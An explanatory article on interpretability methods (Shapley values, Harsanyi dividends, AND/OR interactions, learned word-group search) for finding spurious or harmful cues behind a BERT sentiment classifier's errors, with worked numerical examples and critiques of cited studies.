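# Using explanations to find spurious or harmful learned patterns behind a text classifier's mistakes

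## What a wrong prediction can reveal about what a classifier learned

A text classifier assigns a label, such as positive or negative, to a piece of text, and sometimes the label is wrong. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Multivariate Shapley Interactions in DNNs*, give an example from a film review: "if steven soderbergh's 'solaris' is a failure it is a glorious failure". The human label is positive, but the classifier predicted negative. The classifier was a version of Google's language model BERT, a deep neural network (DNN), that the researchers had trained to judge film reviews. A plausible explanation is that the model had learned to treat "is a failure" as a strong sign of a bad review, and did so here even though the second half of the sentence reverses the meaning.

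A cue is any word, phrase or other property of a text that moves a classifier towards a label. Classifiers learn cues from labelled examples, and nobody writes the cues down, so developers often do not know which ones a model uses. Explanation methods can help them find out by measuring how far each word, or each group of words acting together, moved the output on a given text. When a text is misclassified, these measurements can point to a cue that caused the mistake. Developers can then look for the same cue elsewhere and, if it should be removed, repair the model.

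### From words to a label

BERT turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and a final layer turns those numbers into one score for each label. Call the two scores z_pos and z_neg. A function known as the softmax converts them into probabilities:

p_pos = exp(z_pos) / (exp(z_pos) + exp(z_neg))

The result depends only on the gap between the scores. For example, if z_pos is 1 and z_neg is 2, the positive label gets a probability of about 0.27 and the classifier outputs negative. Zhang and colleagues explain the correct label's score before the softmax, which is z_pos for the Solaris sentence.

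An investigator can find which words lower a classifier's positive score by masking them, which means replacing the numbers that represent each word with zeros, and then running the model again. The resulting score is written v(S), where S is the set of words left unmasked, and v(N) is the score for the full sentence. If masking "is a failure" raises the score above v(N), that phrase was lowering the positive score in that sentence. Zhang and colleagues compare many such maskings to divide a sentence into groups of words that act together.

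Their classifier learned from SST-2, the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013), in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, built the treebank from 11,855 sentences in Rotten Tomatoes reviews. A parser split the sentences into 215,154 phrases, and three people rated each phrase on a slider with 25 positions. The raters saw phrases in random order, without the surrounding sentence. SST-2 drops the neutral middle of this scale and labels the rest positive or negative.

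Many of its entries are therefore fragments with their own labels. The sample entry on the dataset's page at Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, is "hide new secretions from the parental units", labelled negative. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) uses a copy with 67,349 texts, more than five times the number of sentences in the treebank. In the Solaris case, a rater who saw only "is a failure" would call it negative, and a model that learned to do the same would be fitting its training data correctly.

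BERT dates from 2018, but fine-tuned encoders like it (pretrained models that developers train further on labelled examples) are still used in 2026, alongside large language models that receive the list of labels in a prompt. On SST-2, Valdes Gonzalez measured a macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that weighs the labels equally, of 94.42 for BERT and 94.41 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, with a few examples in its prompt. The estimated cost per million texts was about $8 for BERT and $600 for Claude. BERT also exposes its scores, which commercial interfaces to language models usually do not. Reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, are similar to classifiers but output a number instead of a label.

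### Three claims about one fragment

An investigator who suspects "is a failure" may be making any of three claims, and each needs evidence of its own.

The most modest claim is that the fragment moved the output on this particular sentence. Masking tests this local effect directly by changing the sentence and recording what happens to the score.

Reliance means that the model uses the pattern across many texts. A pattern can affect the prediction for one text without the model relying on it in this sense. The Solaris sentence contains "failure" twice and opens with "if", and the fragment may lower the score only alongside those words. It might have very little effect in a sentence such as "the hero is a failure and the film adores him". To claim reliance, the investigator has to measure the fragment's effect in other sentences.

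A classifier's reliance on a pattern is a flaw only if developers ought to remove it, given what the classifier is for. Most reviewers who write that a film "is a failure" mean it, so a classifier that ignored the phrase would probably make more mistakes. Suppose 95 out of 100 reviews containing the phrase are labeled negative. A model that always treats the phrase as negative will misclassify the other five. Someone who examines only those five errors will find the same phrase behind each one and may mistake a useful cue for a flaw.

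Whether a learned pattern counts as a defect depends largely on how the investigator describes it. Treating "is a failure" as negative is sensible, but treating it as negative even when the rest of the sentence reverses its meaning is a defect. A single mistake is not enough to tell which description fits the model.

Another misclassified review in Zhang and colleagues' paper shows how a generally sound pattern can fail. The reviewer says that the longer the film goes on, "the worse it gets, but it's actually pretty good" in the first few minutes. The review is labeled negative, but BERT predicted positive, possibly because it gave more weight to what follows "but". That rule is usually right in English, and Socher and colleagues counted it as a success when their own model learned that the phrase after "but" dominates. It fails here because the praise covers only the first few minutes of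 the film.

Zhang and colleagues say these examples reflect "representation flaws" in the network. Their evidence is measurements on individual sentences, which can support a local effect. They did not test whether the same fragments mislead the model in other reviews, or whether the model would do better without them. It is therefore still unknown whether the model generally relies on the fragments in the Solaris sentence, and whether doing so is a flaw.

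### Spurious and harmful patterns

When researchers call a classifier's reliance on a pattern a flaw, they usually mean that the pattern is spurious or harmful. A spurious pattern predicts the label in the training data but is not a valid reason for it. A harmful pattern wrongs or disadvantages people when the classifier uses it, whether or not it predicts the label.

*The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) discusses a spurious pattern that does little harm. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, 95% of the images of people with blond hair show women, so models trained to identify hair colour tend to use gender as well. The paper's example of a harmful pattern is Amazon's automated résumé screener, which ranked women's applications lower because it had learned from résumés that came mostly from men. Such a pattern would disadvantage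 women even if it matched the company's past decisions perfectly.

Services that screen online comments for hate speech can rely on a pattern that is both spurious and harmful. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five commercial services during 2024 and found that the services often rely on group names, such as "black", to predict hate speech. One test set held 400 texts about Jewish people, half of them toxic. Google's service flagged 385 of the texts, including at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. The services also tended to flag replies that argue against hate speech and slurs that members of a group have reclaimed. They missed between a third and three quarters of the toxic texts in ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection of mostly implicit hate speech.

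Hartmann and colleagues compared error rates across eight groups, swapped only the group's name in otherwise identical sentences, and measured how much individual words contributed to the scores. The results agreed, which is evidence of more than a local effect. It is reasonable to conclude that the models relied on the group names, even though the auditors could not inspect the models' inner workings.

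Researchers use the word "spurious" in several ways. In statistics it describes a correlation that is not causal, but Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers on the subject and found only 12 that used the word this way. Researchers more often called a correlation spurious because it fails to hold on new data (44% of papers), is irrelevant to the task (36%), causes harm (28%) or is not one that a human would use (18%); a paper could give more than one of these reasons. Bell and Wang's example of a case where all four reasons could apply is a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise a metal token in the corner of chest X-rays. Technicians at different hospitals placed the token in slightly different positions, and its position predicted how common the disease was.

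The phrase "is a failure" does much better on the same tests. It is relevant to whether a review is favourable, a human reader would use it, it should still be predictive on new reviews, and it doesn't harm anyone in particular. Any argument that the model's use of the phrase is a flaw has to rest on what the model does when the context reverses the phrase's meaning.

The hate-speech case shows why the definition of a spurious pattern matters. Bell and Wang call the correlation between mentions of minority groups and toxicity "non-spurious" because it is stable and people really do direct a great deal of abuse at those groups. But naming a group is not a valid reason to call a comment hateful, and a classifier that treats it as one penalises innocent mentions. The pattern is therefore spurious by the test of valid reasons. Bell and Wang conclude that whether a pattern is spurious depends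 on what the developer intends the model to do, so anyone who calls a model's reliance on a pattern a flaw has to state that purpose and argue from it.

### Whether the mistake is the model's

All of this assumes that the model was wrong, but a prediction counts as a mistake whenever it disagrees with the recorded label. The label may be wrong, or the text may not have one right answer.

de Andrade, Cunha and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Hardest Errors of Contextual Embedding Based Classifiers*, a paper from the language-learning conference CoNLL, tried to separate these cases. They trained BERT on one collection of Amazon product reviews and two of film reviews, PangMovie and VaderMovie. They then ran five classifiers on BERT's representations of the texts and kept only the texts that all five got wrong. From each collection they drew 60 of these at random. Eight evaluators, half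 with a background in computer science and half in linguistics, judged the sample, with four people reading each text. The first question was who had misclassified it.

| | Amazon | PangMovie | VaderMovie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts that all five classifiers got wrong | 216 | 120 | 85 |
| Evaluators blamed the model | 50% | 65% | almost 80% |
| Evaluators blamed the human label | 33% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
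| Evaluators did not know or did not agree | about 16% | 18.3% | 15% |

In the Amazon sample, the evaluators agreed with the model on 20 of the 60 predictions counted as errors. One review labeled positive reads "Rope completely broke off after a couple of months". An investigator who looked for a harmful cue behind the model's prediction here would be trying to explain an error when the prediction was correct.

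PangMovie holds 10,662 snippets, the same number as the collection Socher and colleagues started from. In that collection, each snippet's label reflected the writer's view in the whole review. A favourable review can contain an unfavourable line, which may account for some of the wrong labels. Socher and colleagues avoided this problem by having people rate every phrase directly, though they also found that many of the sentences could be considered neutral.

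In the second question, evaluators chose among six answers for why the text had been hard: sarcasm, ambivalence, too few cues in the text, a wrong prediction despite available cues, a wrong label in the dataset, and none of these. Ambivalence, where praise and complaint balance, was the most common reason in the Amazon sample, at 30% of texts (the paper's introduction gives 40%). Sarcasm hardly occurred there but accounted for more than 23% of cases in film reviews. Wrong predictions despite available cues made up 25% of the Amazon sample, 26.7% of PangMovie and 36.7% of VaderMovie. The evaluators reached no consensus about the reason for 11 Amazon texts, 9 PangMovie texts and 9 VaderMovie texts.

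Wrong predictions made despite available cues are the most promising material for finding learned patterns. De Andrade and colleagues re-examined 52 of them using ten linguistic categories: amplifiers such as "very" and "too", reducers such as "kind of", comparisons, contrasts, negation, modal verbs, idioms, unusual spelling, new words and world knowledge. Comparisons and contrasts explained 54.6% of the Amazon cases. Missing world knowledge, for instance about a director's reputation, explained a third of the VaderMovie cases. Idioms and new words together explained 37.6% of the PangMovie cases. These percentages are rough because they are based on sets of only 14, 16 and 22 texts.

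The sample also deliberately includes only errors that five classifiers shared, so the proportions may not carry over to a classifier's ordinary mistakes. The evaluators worked from the texts, so their agreement that a sentence's meaning depends on a negation does not establish that the negation caused the model's error. Nobody masked the negation to test this. The Solaris sentence would probably count as a wrong prediction despite available cues, since it contains "glorious", though some readers might find a glorious failure ambivalent. Neither answer identifies the words that drove BERT's score.

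### The order of the work

An investigation that begins with a wrong prediction proceeds in these steps:

1. Check the label and the text, to make sure that the mistake is the model's.
2. Measure how the words of the text act together on the output.
3. Extract the word groups that pushed the model towards the wrong label.
4. Check that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes what the model computes.
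5. Test on other texts whether the model relies on the pattern.
6. Decide whether that reliance is a flaw, given what the classifier is for.
7. Repair the classifier, and test whether the diagnosis was right.

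## Measuring how words act together

One way to find the words behind a prediction is to give each word a score, called an attribution, for how much it contributed to the output. These scores can mislead when words change each other's meaning. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025), a paper on finding interactions in long texts, gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". A classifier judges the review positive, and methods that score single words give positive scores to both "never" and "fails". A developer who saw only those scores might conclude that the model treats "fails" as praise.

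*Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas and colleagues, 2024) measured how different combinations of words in a sentence containing "never" and "fails" affected the output of a version of BERT trained on IMDb film reviews. Each of those two words had a strongly negative effect alone, but together they had a strongly positive one. The full sentence scored +0.98, and masking "never" lowered the score to −0.96.

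The positive effect of "never fails" comes from an interaction, the part of the words' joint effect that their separate effects do not explain. A method that scores only single words has to divide this effect between them, so "never" and "fails" both look positive.

### An example with three words

Measures of interaction start from v(S), the model's output when only the words in S are unmasked. A text of six words has 2^6 = 64 masked versions, counting the full text and the fully masked one. The arithmetic is easier to follow with three words, "never", "fails" and "impress", and invented values for the positive score:

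| Words left unmasked | v |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| never | −1 |
| fails | −2 |
| impress | 2 |
| never, fails | 1 |
| never, impress | 0 |
| fails, impress | −1 |
| never, fails, impress | 3 |

As in the real measurements, "never" and "fails" are negative alone and positive together, and masking "never" in the full text turns a positive score into a negative one. A real classifier usually gives a nonzero score even when every word is masked. In that case, the measures below explain the difference between the full text's score and the fully masked score.

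### The Shapley value

The best-known single-word score comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its players. Here the words are the players and the model's output is what they earn. Suppose an investigator starts with everything masked, unmasks the words one at a time and records how much each word changes the output. The changes depend on the order, so the Shapley value averages them over all possible orders:

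| Order of unmasking | never | fails | impress |
|---|---|---|---|
| never, fails, impress | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| never, impress, fails | −1 | +3 | +1 |
| fails, never, impress | +3 | −2 | +2 |
| fails, impress, never | +4 | −2 | +1 |
| impress, never, fails | −2 | +3 | +2 |
| impress, fails, never | +4 | −3 | +2 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **1.17** | **0.17** | **1.67** |

In the third row, for example, "fails" takes the output from 0 to −2, "never" takes it from −2 to 1, and "impress" takes it from 1 to 3.

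The general formula for a word w in a text with the set of words N is:

φ(w) = Σ [|S|! (|N| − |S| − 1)! / |N|!] × [v(S ∪ {w}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of words that leaves out w, and |S| is the number of words in S. The first bracket is the share of orderings in which exactly the words in S come before w. The second is the change that w makes when the words in S are already visible.

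Zhang and colleagues build their measure on the Shapley value because it is the only way of dividing the output among words that has the following four properties. The values add up to the total change in output. Two words that make the same difference in every context get the same value. A word that always adds the same amount gets that amount as its value. If the output is the sum of two other outputs, each word's value is the sum of its values for those two. These are good rules for dividing credit, but they do not ensure that a word's value describes how the word affects the output.

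With a value of 0.17, "fails" looks almost neutral, yet it changes the output by at least 2 points in every row. It lowers the score when "never" is masked and raises it when "never" is visible, so the changes nearly cancel out in the average. The Banzhaf value, a related measure that gives every set S equal weight, is exactly 0 for "fails", as it would be for a word the model ignored. But masking "fails" in the full text lowers the score from 3 to 0.

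Very different models can also have the same Shapley values, so an investigator cannot tell them apart from those values alone. A classifier that only added 1.17 points for "never", 0.17 for "fails" and 1.67 for "impress" would have the same three Shapley values as the model in the example, and the same full score of 3. Masking "never" would lower this classifier's score to about 1.83, but it lowers the example model's score to −1.

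### AND interactions

A fuller description also gives a score to every group of words. The usual choice is the Harsanyi dividend, named after the game theorist John Harsanyi, who described it in 1963. *Learning to Understand* calls it a Möbius coefficient. For a group S it is:

I_and(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T)

The sum runs over every subset T of S, including the empty set and S itself. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) describes the dividend as the part of the output that the members of a group create together and no smaller subset creates.

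For a pair, the formula takes the output with both words visible, subtracts the output for each word alone, and adds back the fully masked output, which it has subtracted once too often. Larger groups need more corrections of this kind, so the signs alternate. The example gives seven dividends:

| Group | Calculation | Dividend |
|---|---|---|
| never | −1 − 0 | −1 |
| fails | −2 − 0 | −2 |
| impress | 2 − 0 | 2 |
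| never, fails | 1 − (−1) − (−2) + 0 | 4 |
| never, impress | 0 − (−1) − 2 + 0 | −1 |
| fails, impress | −1 − (−2) − 2 + 0 | −1 |
| never, fails, impress | 3 − 1 − 0 − (−1) + (−1) + (−2) + 2 − 0 | 2 |

The separate scores for "never" and "fails" add up to −3, but the two words together score 1, so the pair has a dividend of 4. "Never" and "impress" add up to 1 but together score 0, and "fails" and "impress" add up to 0 but together score −1, so each of these pairs has a dividend of −1. The single-word scores and pair dividends add up to 1. The full score is 3, so the remaining 2 points appear only when all three words are visible.

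Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs*, call the dividend an AND interaction because it counts only when every word in the group is present. In their example, "raining cats and dogs", masking any of the four words removes the sense of heavy rain and the effect that goes with it. In the three-word example, masking "never" removes the four dividends that involve it (−1, 4, −1 and 2). These add up to 4, so the score falls from 3 to −1, as the table of outputs shows.

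The dividends also explain the misleading single-word scores. A word's Shapley value is its own dividend plus an equal share of the dividend of every group it belongs to:

- never: −1 + 4/2 − 1/2 + 2/3 = 1.17
- fails: −2 + 4/2 − 1/2 + 2/3 = 0.17
- impress: 2 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 2/3 = 1.67

"Never" and "fails" each receive 2 points from the phrase "never fails", which is enough to make both of them positive.

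Dividends become less reliable as groups grow, because the dividend of a group of k words combines 2^k outputs and accumulates their noise. Chen and colleagues calculate that if each output has independent noise with variance σ², the dividend has variance 2^k σ². The variance is 4σ² for a pair of words and 1,024σ² for ten, so a large dividend for a long phrase may be mostly noise.

### The benefit of treating words as a group

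Zhang and colleagues use a different measure, written B, to find groups of words that act together. They treat a group as a single player, masking or unmasking all its words at once, and calculate its Shapley value. They then subtract each word's Shapley value, calculated with the group's other words always masked.

For "never fails" this takes four steps:

1. Treat "never fails" as one player and "impress" as the other. The group adds 1 − 0 = 1 if it comes first and 3 − 2 = 1 if it comes after "impress". Its Shapley value is 1.
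2. Mask "fails" and calculate the value of "never". It adds −1 if it comes first and 0 − 2 = −2 after "impress", which averages −1.5.
3. Mask "never" and calculate the value of "fails". It adds −2 if it comes first and −1 − 2 = −3 after "impress", which averages −2.5.
4. Subtract: B = 1 − (−1.5 − 2.5) = 5.

The other members must stay masked in steps 2 and 3 because the ordinary Shapley values of "never" and "fails" already include credit for the phrase. Subtracting those values instead would give 1 − (1.17 + 0.17), or about −0.33, and the two words would appear to counteract each other.

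The pair's dividend was 4, but B is 5, because the dividend measures the joint effect of "never" and "fails" only while "impress" is masked. With "impress" visible, the same calculation gives 3 − 0 − (−1) + 2 = 6, and B is the average of 4 and 6. The difference of 2 is the dividend of all three words, and B includes half of it. For a pair, B is the same as the Shapley interaction index, which averages the pair's joint effect over contexts. Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) use that name in *shapiq*, a software package for computing such scores.

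Both numbers are correct. An investigator can use the dividend to check whether "never fails" works as a cue by itself, and B to measure how much the combination matters across the contexts that this sentence can provide. Such measures can also give conflicting results on real texts, so investigators should report which one they used.

For larger groups, B can hide interactions with opposite signs. For all three words, B is 3 − (−1 − 2 + 2) = 4, which is the sum of the four dividends that involve more than one word (4, −1, −1 and 2). Here the positive interactions outweigh the negative ones, but in another sentence they might cancel out, leaving B close to zero even though the words affected one another strongly.

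### OR interactions

Sometimes any one of several words is enough to produce the same effect. Chen and colleagues give the example "This movie is boring and disappointing", where either adjective could make the review negative. Suppose the positive score is 0 when both adjectives are masked and −2 when at least one is visible. The dividends are then −2 for "boring", −2 for "disappointing" and +2 for the pair.

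The +2 corrects for counting the same effect twice. It does not mean that the model scores films positively for being both boring and disappointing. The sign of an interaction shows whether the joint output is above or below the sum of the separate effects, so two negative words can have a positive interaction.

An OR interaction describes this case more simply. It takes effect when at least one word in the group is present:

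I_or(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(N∖T)

As before, the sum runs over every subset T of the words in S. N∖T means all the words in the text except those in T, so the calculation masks words in the full text instead of revealing words in a masked text. For the two adjectives, it gives an OR interaction of −2 for the pair and 0 for each word alone.

*Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2021) presents Integrated Hessians, a method that uses the model's gradients to measure how much one word changes another word's attribution. For the sentence "this movie was not bad", the method found a positive interaction between "not" and "bad" in a model that correctly predicted positive. In a simpler model that got the sentence wrong, it found mostly negative interactions.

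*How does This Interaction Affect Me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) introduces Archipelago, which finds pairs of words that interact, merges overlapping pairs into groups, and scores each group by its total effect when everything else is masked. "Bad, awful" therefore gets a negative score even though the interaction between the two words is positive, and "never fails" in the example would score 1.

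### What the matching theorem guarantees

Researchers often use AND and OR interactions together. They split the output into two parts, v = v_and + v_or, and calculate AND interactions from the first part and OR interactions from the second. A result known as the universal matching theorem states that the interactions then reproduce the output on every masked version of the text. If only the words in T are unmasked:

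v(T) = v(none) + Σ I_and(S) + Σ I_or(S)

The first sum covers every group entirely within T, and the second covers every group sharing at least one word with T. The complete list of interactions for "Her acting never fails to impress" is enough to calculate all 64 outputs without running the model again. Interactions are therefore a sound basis for claims about local effects. If the calculated effect of masking "never" is a 4-point drop in the score, masking it in the same way will lower the model's score by exactly that amount.

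The match follows from how the interactions are defined and would hold for any table of numbers, so the theorem does not show that the network computes its answer by adding up these interactions. The eight scores in the three-word example were invented, not produced by a network, and their dividends still reproduce them exactly. Muschalik and colleagues likewise present dividends as a way to represent any cooperative game, whatever produced its payoffs.

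Different sets of interactions can also match the same outputs. For "boring" and "disappointing", three AND interactions fit as well as a single OR interaction. Chen and colleagues prove that the match holds however the output is divided between v_and and v_or, and conclude that a match is "not the ultimate guarantee" of a faithful explanation. A common remedy is to search for the split that minimizes the total size of the interactions, on the principle that the simplest explanation is the most likely to be right. When Chen and colleagues ran this search from two starting points on the same BERT model and SST-2 sentence, the two sets of strongest interactions overlapped by only 21%.

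One proposal is to keep the interactions that appear in several models trained for the same task. This should remove some interactions that the search found by chance. But two models could share an interaction because they learned similar behaviour from similar data, even if they produce it differently.

There is better evidence that interactions capture something real about a model's behaviour. A text of 20 words has about a million dividends, and reproducing random outputs would take most of them. Kang and colleagues (2024) tested three models on inputs with about 20 parts and reproduced the outputs almost perfectly with a few thousand dividends. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports only small errors for large language models when keeping just the strongest 3% or 5% of AND and OR interactions. The models' responses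 to masking therefore have a fairly simple structure, though a shortened list of interactions matches them only approximately.

Qin and colleagues go further and treat interactions as the "detailed inference patterns that constitute the LLM's internal logic". *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024), which applies AND and OR interactions to legal cases, makes a weaker claim, that the theorem "partially guarantees" that each interaction can roughly represent a pattern the model uses. The weaker claim is easier to defend because the theorem and the tests of simplicity concern only the model's outputs. As *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out, knowing which outputs a model gives for which inputs does not reveal how it produces them.

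Outputs alone can't always show how a network combines words. For example, a network could handle "not gas" by suppressing ideas related to gas, or by building a new representation that favours solids and liquids. Either process could produce the same outputs and therefore the same interactions. To tell them apart in two language models, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, switched off some internal components and examined what others produced. They found that both models use both processes, and that building a new representation contributes more.

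Zhou and colleagues also found opposing processes within models. They gave six models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ___". Adding the negation almost always moved the models towards the right answer, yet they preferred it only 45% to 58% of the time. This was because components in later layers promoted the word that would have been correct without the negation. Switching off attention in the later layers raised one model's accuracy from 45.2% to 65.9%. An interaction calculated from the outputs would show only the net result of these processes, so a weak interaction between "not" and "amphibian" would not prove that the network failed to process the negation.

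*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) sets a stricter standard by requiring a full explanation to be an algorithm essentially equivalent to the one the network carries out. A list of interactions can reproduce the network's outputs on masked texts, but it does not identify the internal steps that produced them.

The theorem also covers only masked versions of one text. The interactions in "Her acting never fails to impress" cannot be used to calculate the score of "His singing never fails to annoy", even though both contain "never fails to". Even trivial changes to the surrounding text can alter interactions. Qin and colleagues compared interactions before and after edits to a prompt, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". In the examples they plotted where the model's answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the strong interactions still changed sign, more than doubled or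 fell by more than half. The theorem applies to each prompt separately, so it does not imply that an interaction found with one prompt will be similar in the other.

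## Finding the word groups behind a wrong prediction

The measures in the previous section score a group of words that someone has already chosen. An investigator with a wrong prediction has to find the group first, and the 12 words of the Solaris review can form 4,083 groups of two or more.

Researchers had proposed methods for this search by 2018, and three papers extended the work in 2020. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020) introduced HEDGE, which divides a text into smaller and smaller pieces. *Building Interpretable Interaction Trees for Deep NLP Models* (Die Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) does the opposite, joining single words into larger and larger pieces. Later that year, Hao Zhang and colleagues, from the same Shanghai Jiao Tong University group as Die Zhang, posted the paper with the Solaris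 example. The AI conference AAAI published both Shanghai papers in 2021. All three methods consider only groups of neighbouring words, which leaves 66 candidates in the Solaris review.

### Splitting a run of words

The method of Hao Zhang and colleagues works on part of a sentence at a time:

1. Choose a run of neighbouring words, A, that is shorter than the sentence.
2. Split A into groups of neighbouring words. A run of m words has m − 1 gaps, and each gap either is a boundary or isn't, so there are 2^(m−1) possible splits.
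3. Calculate the Shapley value of each group, treating it as a single player and keeping the rest of A masked. Add up the values.
4. Find the split with the highest total and the split with the lowest.
5. Subtract the lowest total from the highest. The difference, T, measures how strongly the words in the run interact.

In symbols, where Ω is a split and C is a group in it:

T(A) = max_Ω Σ φ(C) − min_Ω Σ φ(C)

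The invented scores for "never", "fails" and "impress" can serve as an example again. If the run consists of these three words and the rest of the sentence has no effect on the score, a group's Shapley value is the score with only that group visible.

| Split | Total |
|---|---|
| never fails impress | 3 |
| never fails / impress | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| never / fails impress | −1 − 1 = −2 |
| never / fails / impress | −1 − 2 + 2 = −1 |

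The highest total is 3 and the lowest is −2, so T is 5. Using both extremes avoids a weakness of B, in which positive and negative interactions can cancel out. T is still only a stand-in for the combined size of all the interactions, which here is 4 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 8. *Interpreting Multivariate Interactions in DNNs* (2020), the first version of the paper, compared the two quantities on runs of up to four words and found that they tended to rise together.

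Keeping the three words separate gives a total of −1, and the total for any other split differs from that only by the interactions inside its groups. The split with the highest total is therefore the one whose interactions have the largest sum, and its groups need not have the highest scores. "Boring" and "disappointing", for example, had an interaction of +2 although both lower the positive score, so this split would join them. An investigator needs to check a group's own score before concluding that the group pushed the model towards a label.

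Two splits tie for the highest total in the example, one with "impress" in the group and one without it. They tie because the interactions of "impress" with the other words (−1, −1 and 2) cancel out. The method therefore would not show whether the model's cue is "never fails" or the longer phrase.

### Learning where the boundaries go

A run of ten words can be split in 512 ways. Computing each exact Shapley value also requires running the model on a set of masked texts that doubles in size with every word outside the run. Hao Zhang and colleagues avoid most of this computation by learning the boundaries from samples.

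Each gap in the run has a probability that the words on either side belong together. The program draws random splits from these probabilities. For a run of six words, it might draw 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, which joins the first three words, leaves the fourth alone and joins the last two. It estimates each group's Shapley value by adding the group to randomly chosen sets of visible words and averaging the change in the classifier's output.

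To update the probability for one gap, the program compares the draws that joined the two words with the draws that separated them. If joining gave a higher average total, the probability goes up. Repeating this many times should move the probabilities towards the split that maximises the total, and a second search that lowers the total finds the minimising split. The amount of computation depends on the number of updates and samples, multiplied by the lengths of the sentence and the run, so it no longer doubles with each extra word.

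In the three-word example, suppose both probabilities start at 0.5. Joining "never" and "fails" gives an average total of 3, and separating them gives −1.5, so the first probability rises quickly. At the second gap, joining gives an average of 0.5 and separating gives 1, so the second probability falls slowly. But once the first probability reaches 1, both choices at the second gap give a total of 3, so the second probability stays at whatever value it has reached.

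The same behaviour appeared in a function that added two variables. The probability for that gap never settled at 0 or 1, because either choice was correct. A probability that stays between 0 and 1 can be a useful warning that the boundary is arbitrary, and an investigator who looks only at the final groups will miss this warning.

### Checks on functions with known groups

Nobody has a list of the true word groups inside BERT. Hao Zhang and colleagues therefore tested the search on functions that they had written themselves, with 10,000 functions of each of three kinds:

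- sums and products, such as x1 + x2 × x3 + x4 × x5 + x6 + x7
- combinations of AND and OR, such as x1 OR (x2 AND x3) OR (x4 AND x5) OR x6 OR x7
- sums of powers, such as x1^x2 + x3^x4 + x5 + x6

Every variable was 0 or 1. The maximising split should join variables that the function multiplies or links with AND, and separate those it links with OR. The researchers left additions out of the scoring because adding variables creates no interaction between them. The table gives the share of operations whose variables each method grouped correctly.

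| Method | Sums and products | AND and OR | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 0.500 | 0.503 | 0.506 |
| Merging by the importance of single variables | 1.000 | 0.523 | 0.846 |
| Merging by the interaction of pairs | 1.000 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Learned split | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The learned split is almost perfect, but so is the split from a much simpler method that merges pairs with a positive interaction, so the test gives little reason to prefer this search to a pairwise one. The test is good evidence that the search works when a function has a clean structure, but the scores of a trained network are unlikely to be so cleanly structured.

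The first version of the paper also compares the methods on a few real sentences. Merging pairs sometimes put the whole run into one group, while merging by importance rarely produced groups of more than two words. The researchers preferred their own groups because they usually fitted the grammar better. A better grammatical fit makes the groups easier to read, but it is not evidence that BERT uses them.

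They then checked T itself on BERT and four other networks, using SST-2 and CoLA, a dataset for judging whether sentences are grammatically acceptable. For sentences of fewer than 12 words, they calculated T exactly by trying every split and every masking. The learned value came close to the exact one after about 100 rounds of updates. When they repeated the calculation with new samples, using more than 1,000 each time, the results differed on average by less than 10% of T. They considered the measure stable enough above 2,000 samples.

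The groups can change between runs of the search even when T stays the same. In the three-word example, two splits tie, and T is 5 for both. Anyone who plans to act on a particular phrase should repeat the search several times to check whether the same phrase comes back.

### The three misclassified reviews

Hao Zhang and colleagues applied the method to three SST-2 reviews that BERT had misclassified. For each, they show the maximising split, labelled as favouring the incorrect prediction, and the minimising split, labelled as favouring the correct one.

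The researchers discuss only one of the three in detail. The review describes a film that follows *The Ring* as "a similarly morose and humorless horror movie" but commends "its straight-ahead approach to creepiness". It is labelled positive, but BERT predicted negative. They analysed two runs from the sentence. Maximising produced the group "humorless horror movie", which they say led to the negative prediction. Minimising produced a long group beginning "is to be commended", which they describe as evidence for the positive label.

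This explanation of the mistake is plausible. Calling a film "humorless" is usually a criticism, but a horror film doesn't need jokes, and a classifier might well miss the difference. But the researchers do not report what happened to the prediction when they masked only "humorless horror movie". The sentence also contains "morose" and "flawed", and either word could have influenced the prediction just as much.

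For the Solaris review, the paper shows the groups only through the colouring in a figure. The search appears to have covered only the second half of the sentence, "it is a glorious failure". If so, it treated the earlier phrase "is a failure" as context and could not have returned it as a group. It is still plausible that BERT had learned to follow "is a failure", but this analysis did not test that. An investigator could test it by applying the search to the first half of the sentence, or to a run of words that covers both uses of "failure".

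The choice of run also matters in the remaining review, about a film that gets worse the longer it goes on. The run appears to stop after "actually pretty good", so no group could include "in the first few minutes", the words that limit the praise. The paper states that the runs in its examples of correctly classified reviews were random, but gives no rule for choosing them in the misclassified ones.

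Three selected examples also can't show how often the method finds a useful group. A BERT classifier that Chen, Zheng and Ji trained on the same dataset was right 92.4% of the time, which would mean about 138 mistakes on the 1,821 test reviews. Hao Zhang and colleagues don't report a rate over all of their model's errors. The method might find a clear cause for most errors, or mostly return groups that nobody could interpret.

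### Deciding which output to explain

The paper's definition of v also conflicts with its figure. Hao Zhang and colleagues define v as the score of the true label, which for the Solaris review is the positive label, so the maximising split should show words that work together in favour of the correct label. In the figure, maximising favours the incorrect prediction instead.

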